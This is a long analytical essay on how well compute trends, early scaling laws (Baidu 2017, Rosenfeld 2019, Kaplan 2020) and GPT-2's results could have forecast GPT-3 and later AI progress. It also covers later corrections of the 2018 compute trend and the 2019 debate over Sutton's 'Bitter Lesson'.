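Hernandez gave the threshold idea more weight. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that a human brain is mostly a chimpanzee brain with about four times the computing power. If so, a modest increase in scale once made an enormous difference to ability. He acknowledged that people dispute this, and concluded only that everyone should be very uncertain about what a large increase in compute might do.

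Garfinkel's argument also depends on how accurately people had judged the abilities of the systems of 2018. If people had underrated them, the return on past compute was higher than it appeared. Abilities were especially hard to judge outside games, because other tasks usually had no agreed score.

### What would settle the disagreement?

The best test would have been to measure the return on compute directly, by training the same kind of network at several sizes and recording how its loss changed with compute. Hestness and colleagues had begun to do this by 2017. Researchers could then have tested what a lower loss enabled a model to do.

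It would also have helped to know how much of the past progress came from better methods. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a transformer outperformed an earlier type of translation network three years later with 61 times less training compute, and that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with about eight times less. If much of the progress came from better methods, compute had contributed even less than Garfinkel's reading implied. But progress would then also be less likely to stall when laboratories stopped buying more chips, because better methods would let them do more with the chips they had.

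The last unknown was what a very large amount of compute would do outside games. The biggest runs on OpenAI's chart trained game-playing systems, so the chart could not show what the same compute would do for language, and someone had to pay for an experiment to find out.

### Extending the line to GPT-3

The simplest way to use the 2018 trend as a forecast is to extend it from the largest run on the chart. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months later. With a doubling every 3.4 months,

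1,860 × 2^(31 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1,860 × 556 ≈ 1.03 million petaflop/s-days.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. The extrapolated figure was about 280 times higher. The compute used in the largest known training run had only about doubled in 31 months.

The forecast would have been far too high even after allowing for uncertainty in the growth rate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later re-estimated the trend for nearly the same years from 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had used. Its 95% interval for the doubling time was 2.8 to 6.2 months. Even the slowest growth rate in that range predicts about 60,000 petaflop/s-days by May 2020, 16 times the actual figure. The interval covers the uncertainty in fitting a line to past data, but not the chance that laboratories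 would stop following the trend.

Companies had not run out of money either. By Carey's method, staying on the trend line until May 2020 would have cost roughly $1 billion to $3 billion for one experiment, well under his limit for a company. GPT-3 probably cost about as much as AlphaGo Zero. The companies could have spent far more, but evidently saw no reason to yet.

An attentive funder could have noticed before 2020 that growth in training compute had stalled. By December 2019 the trend line had reached about 370,000 petaflop/s-days, but no published run had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI Five, at about 770, had used less than half as much as AlphaGo Zero. On Garfinkel's reading, this was a reason to expect slower progress and perhaps to move timelines back. A funder who did so then would have been following the best-known compute trend faithfully, but GPT-3 appeared five months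 later.

Yet GPT-3 surprised people. It used about as much compute as a Go program from two years earlier, but that was a remarkable amount for a language model. It used about 70 times as much as RoBERTa-Large, a language model from the year before, and about 41,000 times as much as the original transformer of June 2017. On OpenAI's trend, compute would have grown about 1,300-fold over those three years. The comparison with the transformer exaggerates the growth somewhat, because the transformer was a translation system trained with little compute, but compute was clearly rising much faster in language models than in the largest training runs across the field.

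Someone trying to anticipate GPT-3 would therefore have learned more by following language models separately than by extending the record. They would also have needed evidence about what those models could do as they grew. The compute chart alone could have led them to predict a training run hundreds of times too large and left them unprepared for GPT-3's abilities.

### Later corrections

In spring 2021, Alex Lyzhov pointed out in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He counted fewer than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. A run in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on the trend line. Although the line had another year to rise, this gap is smaller than the one calculated above, probably because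 he used OpenAI's fitted trend, which passes below AlphaGo Zero.

Readers improved some of Lyzhov's estimates. One noticed that he had confused single TPU chips with boards that carry several, which made his figure for AlphaStar about three times too high. Another passed on a suggestion that disruption in the chip supply had caused the slowdown, and that it might be temporary.

Sevilla and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2022, using data on 123 systems. They separated a small group of very large training runs from the rest. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. The large runs began with AlphaGo in late 2015, at 10 to 100 times the usual scale, and their compute doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups, so the sudden appearance of the large runs made growth look faster than it was in either group. The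 researchers were not confident in the division. They estimated the trend for the large runs from only 16 systems, and its doubling time could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 17 months.

One company's choices strongly influenced all these estimates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from 2024, treats AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers because they used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, but Epoch AI found a slowdown around 2018 even without them. It suggested an explanation, though it lacked the evidence to confirm it. Early deep learning projects may have been small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could expand quickly with modest clusters of chips. They would then have needed large dedicated clusters to go beyond roughly 10²² operations,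 or a little over 100 petaflop/s-days.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

| Estimate | Runs and years covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Selected large runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | Largest runs, 2018–2021 | Over 3 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
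| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time, 2018–2024, without the two AlphaGo outliers | About 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |

Rapid growth therefore resumed, but at a slower rate than OpenAI had measured. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. This is close to Carey's median figure for a human childhood, which the 2018 trend would have reached in early 2021. Spending also rose later than he had projected. At his rates, a single experiment would have cost $1 billion by about the start of 2021. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, expected runs costing nearly that much in 2024.

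Open Philanthropy was funding Sevilla when the 2022 study appeared. It could probably have commissioned a version in 2019, since the papers on earlier systems were already public. The overall results would have given it little reason to hurry, because they would have shown slower growth than OpenAI had reported and no new compute record in two years. A separate trend for language models would have been more useful. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute used to train them grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, and that the largest of them caught up with the rest of the field around mid-2020.

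## Were scaling laws already known before 2020?

A forecast based on compute needs an estimate of how much extra compute will improve a model. Hestness, Narang and colleagues supplied much of that estimate in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), five months before OpenAI published its compute trend. They worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and found that a model's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grows. By September 2019, another group had extended this work to include model size. The main idea of the January 2020 paper was therefore public before the cutoff, but nobody had yet shown what it implied for the abilities of language models.

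### What a power law looks like

A power law is a relation of the form

y = a × xᵇ.

Whenever x grows by some factor, y changes by a fixed factor too. If b is −0.5, for example, four times as much x halves y, whether x starts at a hundred or a billion. Taking logarithms gives

log y = log a + b × log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. On a log-log plot, where equal distances along each axis stand for equal multiplications, a power law therefore appears as a straight line.

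If the line shows how a model's error falls with more data, a smaller *a* lowers the whole line, reducing error by the same percentage at every dataset size. A more negative *b* makes the line steeper, so the percentage reduction grows as data increases.

When you estimate how often a coin lands heads by flipping it, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so b is −0.5. According to Hestness and colleagues, theorists had predicted since around 1990 that learning machines would follow similar curves, mostly with exponents of −0.5 or −1. The Baidu group wanted to know whether real systems matched these predictions.

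### The Baidu experiments

For the 2017 paper "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically", researchers at Baidu tested four kinds of task: translation from German to English, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took leading network designs and a large dataset, then drew samples that roughly doubled in size at each step, with the largest about 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They first searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out data when trained on the smallest sample. They used that result to estimate a range of network sizes for the next sample, trained networks in that range, kept the best one, and repeated the process for each larger sample. The training took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs lasted six weeks.

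Researchers had to adjust the network size because a fixed network eventually stops benefiting from more data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

Once the training set was large enough, error followed a power law in every task. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did little better than guessing, and the power law began above that point. The researchers expected error to stop falling eventually, since some labels are wrong and some words are unpredictable, but they did not reach that point in any real task.

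The exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, much closer to zero than theory had predicted. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents. "Error" means the loss for language modelling and the share of wrong outputs for the other tasks.

| Task | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
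| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times |

Better designs shifted the lines without making them steeper. For word models, Hestness and colleagues compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with a newer, quite different design. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one, but all three models improved at nearly the same rate. Changing the training algorithm lowered the loss of character models by about 5% but hardly affected the exponent. Two very different speech systems had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

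If this held in general, a better design would bring a one-off gain, and further progress would have to come from scale. But they had tested only a handful of designs, which did not include the transformer, then six months old.

### Halving the loss takes 39,000 times the data

The figures for word models come from

10^(−0.0656) ≈ 0.86

and

2^(1 ÷ 0.0656) ≈ 39,000.

The first claim is well supported. The samples ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a dataset of about a billion words, a 400-fold increase that cut the loss by about a third. The second claim extends the line about a hundred times further than anyone had measured, and it is very sensitive to the slope. The paper's appendix gives an exponent of −0.070 for one of the word models, which would put the figure at 20,000. At the top of the measured range, the larger models also began to do worse than the line predicted. More careful tuning closed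 most of the gap, so the researchers attributed it to the difficulty of training large networks and kept the law.

A pessimist could find plenty of support in the results of Hestness and colleagues. Halving the loss of a model trained on a billion words would take 39 trillion words, whereas it would take only four billion at the exponent of −0.5 that theory had suggested. They wrote that language models "will require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy", and they had found nothing that made the slope steeper. They also warned that some large models would take months or years to train, which was impractical on the machines of the time.

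Yet they saw the results mainly as good news. They wrote that the search for better designs depends on "unreliable epiphany", while using more data and computing power is less risky and gives researchers more control. Because progress along a straight line is predictable, a company can budget for it. They told chip designers to expect a predictable gain in accuracy from each faster generation of hardware.

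The paper did not include a law for compute, but a reader could have worked out a rough one. The best two-layer word model grew in proportion to D^0.69, where D is the amount of data. With a fixed number of passes through the data, compute grows with the product of the two:

C ∝ D^0.69 × D = D^1.69,

so L ∝ D^(−0.0656) ∝ C^(−0.039).

Ten times the compute would then cut the loss by about 8.5%, and halving the loss would take about 57 million times as much. That increase would take half a century if compute doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, but a little over seven years at the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018. Whether the law was discouraging therefore depended heavily on how much companies would spend, and the growth of the largest training runs had already stalled by 2019.

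### Earlier learning curves

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, had faced the choice between data and better methods sixteen years earlier. They worked at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker, and decided to test whether more text would help before trying new algorithms. Their task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they didn't have to label examples by hand, just as developers of language models can train on ordinary text today.

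In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained four simple methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". They used up to a billion words of text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. Accuracy was still rising at the end, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in data. They advised their field to put more effort into collecting data and less into comparing algorithms on small datasets. A 2002 reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested this advice by estimating how common individual words are. Many estimates stabilized within a billion words, but some did not.

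Baidu had also published a scaling result for speech two years before the Hestness paper. In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on between 120 and 12,000 hours of English. The share of words it got wrong fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. They called this a power law, with errors falling by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. Their figures fit this only loosely, since the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%. This is probably because they kept the network at 68 million parameters, and a network of fixed size gains less and less from extra data.

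In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained an image network at Google on 300 million pictures, about 250 times as many as in the standard dataset. They found that performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Larger networks gained more from the extra data. On a test of finding objects in pictures, a 152-layer network improved by 3 points and a 50-layer network by 1.87.

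If accuracy rises logarithmically with data, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points, which cannot continue past 100%. If error instead falls as a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining errors. The two patterns can look alike over a narrow range of data. Hestness and colleagues thought Banko and Brill's error rates followed a power law, and they called it curious that Sun's group had concluded otherwise. In 2017 researchers broadly agreed that more data helped, but had not settled on a formula for how much.

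### Data and model size in one formula

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined the two quantities that earlier studies had mostly treated separately. For n training examples and m parameters, the core of their formula is

error ≈ a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c.

The first part of the formula is error from too little data, the second is error from too small a model, and c is error that neither more data nor a larger model can remove. With a fixed model, more data shrinks the first part until the second makes up most of the remaining error. This explains why Baidu's small speech networks stopped improving. A further adjustment covers models and datasets so small that the system only guesses.

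They fitted the formula to six image datasets and three language datasets. To limit computation, they used the same training settings at every size, whereas the Baidu group had repeatedly searched for good settings. They then used small runs, with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and up to an eighth of the data, to predict the error of all the larger combinations. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% for images, with a standard deviation of 4.7%, and by 0.5% for a language dataset of 100 million words, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

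Rosenfeld and colleagues also worked out how to reach a given error as cheaply as possible. Compute is proportional to m × n, so they minimised that product while holding the error fixed. At the cheapest point,

α × a × n^(−α) = β × b × m^(−β).

The errors from limited data and limited model size therefore stay in a fixed ratio, and anyone with more compute should increase both data and model size. By September 2019, the public literature contained a method for planning a large training run from small ones. However, the researchers presented it as an example of what their formula could do, and their largest language model had 41 million parameters, about 1/37 as many as GPT-2, which was announced that February.

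### What the January 2020 paper added

Kaplan and colleagues gave three separate laws for the loss of transformer language models:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of training tokens, and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Each law applies when the other quantities are not holding the model back. A tenfold increase cuts the loss by 16% for parameters, 20% for data and 11% for compute. They also combined size and data, in a different form from Rosenfeld's:

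L(N, D) = [(N꜀ ÷ N)^(0.076 ÷ 0.095) + D꜀ ÷ D]^0.095,

where N꜀ and D꜀ are the two large constants from the first two laws, which they adjusted slightly in this fit.

The compute law was the most important addition for a forecaster, because it relates the loss directly to something money can buy. Under the rough law derived above from the 2017 exponents, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 8.5%, compared with the measured 11%. A careful reader in 2018 could therefore have made a fairly close but somewhat too pessimistic forecast. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two groups used different texts, vocabularies and networks. The gap also widens for larger increases in compute. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute under the 2020 law, compared with 57 million times under the rough law.

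Another advance was that the laws held over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The range in data was no wider than Baidu's, at a little over two orders of magnitude. A straight line across eight orders of magnitude is much better evidence than a line across two or three that the trend will continue for another two.

Rosenfeld's group had already fitted a scaling law to a small transformer, but Kaplan and colleagues showed that the design mattered because transformers made better use of long passages than LSTMs. LSTMs of the same size predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later words less well.

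The paper's advice to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model took a precise form:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model about five times larger, use about twice as much data, and stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The paper estimated that this would reach a given loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to its limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

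Kaplan's results implied that model size should grow faster than training data. *How much data do you need?* (2024) describes a later study that revised this, finding that training data should double whenever model size doubles. In the earlier Baidu results, data grew faster than model size, but the Baidu group was looking for the best model for each dataset, without considering a compute budget.

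Kaplan and colleagues also said that they had no theory to explain the laws, and that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Their formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a loss of about 1.7, so the trend had to break by that point, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. A few months later, GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of that point. Someone who took the January formulas at face value might have expected progress to level off soon after GPT-3.

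### The missing link between loss and ability

Under the compute law, a model trained with one petaflop/s-day has a loss of about 2.66, and one trained with GPT-3's compute has a loss of about 1.76. This means the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 7% to 17%. Nothing published before 2020 established what new abilities a model would gain from that improvement.

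In speech recognition and image classification, the curves tracked the mistakes that users cared about. A speech recogniser that gets half as many words wrong is plainly more useful. A language model's loss is harder to interpret because it is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens reveal little about what the model can do. OpenAI's results for four sizes of GPT-2 gave some hints about how loss related to ability, but not enough to plot a curve.

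A model can gain a new ability without any visible effect on its loss curve, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives to these answers from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each answer falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. In the OpenAI experiments, repeating a training run with a different random starting point changed the loss by about 0.02, more than forty times as much.

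The small percentages in the scaling laws can also mislead because part of the loss is unavoidable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance to this floor might matter more than the total loss, and guessed that the floor could be near 1.7. If so, raising compute from one to 1,000 petaflop/s-days, which takes the loss from 2.66 to 1.88, would remove about four-fifths of the avoidable loss. But the guess was highly uncertain, and even a funder who knew the true floor would not have known which abilities models would have near it.

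"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability, just as the smooth growth of an economy gives no clue to the particular technologies behind it. The paper called for research into whether a lower loss led to better results on useful tasks.

This also limits Garfinkel's argument that the return on compute had probably been low. The Baidu exponents measured that return only as a reduction in loss, and nobody could tell whether a reduction of 8.5% was large or small. A funder could have paid for tests of ability at many model sizes in 2019, but the largest language models reported by then had about 11 billion parameters, and GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic emerged mostly above 13 billion.

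### Who noticed?

Specialists knew the Baidu paper. Rosenfeld's group called it the most relevant earlier work on data, and Kaplan and colleagues named it as one of the two studies perhaps closest to their own. It had also reached research on search and question answering by January 2019, when *Impact of Training Dataset Size on Neural Answer Selection Models* (Linjordet and Balog, 2019) cited it as support for a logarithmic relation between data and performance, which the Baidu group had questioned. So even some computer scientists who used the paper had missed its main result. It is hard to find clear evidence that forecasters or philanthropists discussed the paper before 2020.

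People inside the leading laboratories were better placed to know about scaling laws. Amodei worked on the 2015 speech curves at Baidu, co-wrote "AI and Compute" in 2018, and guided OpenAI's scaling-law project. In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld described OpenAI's findings as very similar to his own for language, but at a much larger scale.

OpenAI may have had those findings well before it published them. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues write that a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld's group, with similar predictions about model and dataset size, appeared after they had finished their work. If they mean the paper from September, OpenAI had its main results about four months before the January publication. In the acknowledgements, they thank Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, among others, for discussions and feedback on drafts. At least one member of the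 funder's staff therefore probably knew of the work before the public did, though the acknowledgements don't show whether this was before 2020.

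## What did GPT-2 and earlier language models show?

By the end of 2019, the best public evidence on how much a lower loss improved a model's abilities came from language models that OpenAI and Google had trained since 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, could attempt to translate, summarize and answer factual questions, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. It did most of them badly, but better than smaller versions of the same model.

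### Why predicting the next word might teach more than grammar

A language model can predict some words from grammar alone. After "she has been", a verb ending in "-ing" is a good guess. Other predictions require more than grammar. To give the right answer a high probability after "I paid for the $13 book with a $20 note and got back", a model must subtract, or do something that works like subtraction. Predicting what follows "The battery died on the first day. I would" is easier if the model detects that the customer is unhappy. Training strengthens whatever improves the predictions, so a network that has learned most of the grammar may begin to pick up facts, moods and simple reasoning.

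Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, made this idea more precise. A system built for one task estimates

p(output | input),

while a system for many tasks must also take account of which task someone wants done:

p(output | input, task).

Ordinary text can contain an input, a task and an output. A web page might give an English sentence, the words "in French", and then the translation. The researchers found many such passages in their training text. A model that predicted them as well as possible would therefore have learned to translate.

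Training may never get that far. In early experiments, large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples. A model can also greatly reduce its loss through shallow patterns, such as repeating names from earlier in a passage, without learning the task.

### From the sentiment neuron to BERT

An early sign that a network could learn something more abstract from prediction came from OpenAI in April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) spent a month training a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. They could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy using that unit alone, and with 92.9% using all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at a positive value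 and generated text with the network, the result was positive reviews.

Radford and colleagues suggested that the network had learned sentiment because it helps predict what a reviewer will write next, but they called the explanation an open question. On reviews of businesses, the network's accuracy at classifying sentiment rose by little more than one percentage point even as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. The network also did poorly at judging whether two image captions meant similar things. The researchers proposed training larger models on a wider mix of text.

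Their network was an LSTM, so a computer had to work through each passage one step at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this bottleneck with the transformer. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

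Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V,

where d is the length of each key and softmax is the step that produces the weights. The word "it" can therefore draw directly on a noun fifty words earlier. The transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, using a scale called BLEU that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system had scored 26.4 with more than three times the training compute.

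Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* in June 2018. They trained a transformer to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly trained it further on labelled examples of each task, a step called fine-tuning. GPT set records on nine of 12 tasks. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5%, compared with the previous best of 77.6%.

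OpenAI's post also described what the model could do before fine-tuning. To judge a film review, the researchers added "very" to the end of it and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80% of the time. On tests of this kind, scores rose steadily as the language model improved, though many were still low. The project had used one machine with eight GPUs for a month, and OpenAI saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data.

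Google followed in October with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer trained to fill in the 15% of tokens hidden in each passage, using the words on both sides. This suited it to analysing text rather than writing it. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5 to GPT's 72.8.

Most of BERT's improvement over GPT came from a new training method and about four times as much training text, rather than from a larger model. Devlin and colleagues built one version the same size as GPT, which averaged 79.6 across eight of the tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT. A version three times as large reached 82.1. A reader in late 2018 could reasonably have concluded that new ideas still mattered at least as much as bigger models.

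### What the GPT-2 paper reported

GPT-2 was a more direct test of size because its design was almost the same as GPT's. OpenAI collected its training text from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, using only links that had earned at least three points from users, a rough sign that people had found them worthwhile. The result was about eight million pages and 40 gigabytes of text, or around 10 billion words according to VentureBeat. The researchers removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

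OpenAI trained four GPT-2 models, ranging from 117 million parameters, the size of the original GPT, to 1.5 billion. All the tests were "zero-shot", meaning the models weren't trained on the task. Some results are reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test | Previous best | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion |
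|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 59.2% | 46.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Missing nouns in children's books, accuracy | 85.7% | 87.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Missing names in children's books, accuracy | 82.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| Shuffled news sentences (One Billion Word), perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 |

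The largest GPT-2 model beat the previous best on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, although earlier systems had trained on text supplied with several of them. The exception was a dataset of shuffled sentences, where a model cannot use the surrounding passage as context. Almost every score improved with each increase in model size.

Some of these results need qualification. GPT-2 first scored 52.7% on LAMBADA, because it often chose words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Ruling out very common words raised the score to 63.2%. GPT-2 also scored 70.7% on a test of what pronouns refer to, where the previous best was 63.7%, but that test has only 273 questions. On questions about a document, it scored 55 out of 100, which equalled or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. People score about 89. GPT-2 often answered "who" questions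 by simply picking a name from the document.

Memorisation explained little of GPT-2's performance. Radford and colleagues searched the training text for eight-token sequences from the test sets and found an average of 3.2% of them. When they excluded every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The most useful finding for a forecaster was that GPT-2 still underfitted its data. A model that memorises its training text does much better on that text than on new text. GPT-2's loss was similar on both and fell on both as the models grew. Loss on new text was also still falling with further training. More training or a larger model would therefore probably have reduced it further, even without more data. The researchers compared their results with Baidu's 2017 scaling curves. They said their own results were much noisier across tasks, but suggested that similar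 trends continued beyond a billion parameters.

### Translation, summaries and questions

The researchers had GPT-2 summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after each article and letting the model continue the text. Its summaries averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences chosen at random from the article and 31.6 for the first three sentences. GPT-2 also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. The prompt did help, since the score fell to 15.0 without it.

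To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 several pairs of English and French sentences, then an English sentence to translate. It scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. But the researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from GPT-2's training text. About 10 megabytes of French remained, about one five-hundredth of what systems that learned without translated examples normally used.

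GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while the smallest of the four models in the GPT-2 paper scored below 1%. Systems that could search documents for the answer got 30 to 50%. GPT-2 was more accurate when its confidence was higher, and it answered 63.1% correctly among the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest.

Radford and colleagues wrote that for practical purposes this performance was "still far from use-able". A funder who looked only at the scores had little reason to disagree. But a model trained only to predict text had picked up a little of all three skills, and larger models did better, which was more reason for concern than the scores themselves.

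### The reactions of 2019

Most people paid more attention to GPT-2's writing. Its best-known sample was a news story about scientists discovering unicorns that could talk. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, acknowledged that a good sample usually took several tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. GPT-2 also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

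OpenAI at first released only the smallest model because it feared that people would use the full version to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. It knew that some groups could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would allow time for discussion. In May, having decided that many others could already build something similar, it released the 345-million-parameter model and shared the two larger ones with selected partners.

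Some headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to publish. Critics asked whether OpenAI was right to withhold its code and data, and why a somewhat bigger language model was news at all. One reader, replying to latkes (2019) in the MetaFilter thread *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea". But the lack of a new idea was informative for anyone trying to predict the next model, because if OpenAI had got this far mainly by enlarging GPT, it could enlarge it again without waiting for a discovery.

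Scott Alexander, the essayist who later reviewed Ajeya Cotra's forecast, called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence. He thought that intelligence consists largely of prediction. He also compared GPT-2 with a brain, and the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes his conclusion that "a brain running at 5% capacity is about as good as the best AI" of 2019.

Sarah Constantin, whose 2017 review had found little sign of a deep-learning jump in language, went through the unicorn story line by line in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). She pointed out that the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that the story explained the origin of unicorns by having a human meet a unicorn. People who skim miss such errors, which is why the text seemed better than it was. The essay was reprinted in September 2019 with an introductory note saying that it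 applied equally to the larger versions OpenAI had since released.

Constantin was right about the text, but neither her examples nor Alexander's view of intelligence could show whether a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling method it used. For a fairly small sum, a funder could have paid readers to count the contradictions and check how quickly they declined from the smallest model to the largest, which might have helped answer the question.

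### "The Bitter Lesson"

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, published a short essay that became the best-known argument for scale. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

Sutton's explanation was that researchers plan as if the available computing power were fixed. If it were, building in expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so much more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical research project. By then, the expert knowledge has often made the system too complicated to benefit. Search and learning seemed to be the two methods that could keep making use of more computation.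 His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, objected the following week in his reply, *A Better Lesson*, that people were still supplying the intelligence in other ways. Engineers had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose each network's structure and assembled huge labelled datasets, whereas a person may need only a handful of examples to learn the same thing.

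Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford some training runs, that Moore's law was slowing, and that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concluded that researchers should count all the resources a method uses, including human ingenuity.

In his newsletter *The Bitter Lesson, How to Write X, ML Events in 2019*, the language-processing researcher Sebastian Ruder agreed with Sutton that much of deep learning's success had come from scale. But he thought built-in structure was very valuable where data are scarce, as they are in most practical applications.

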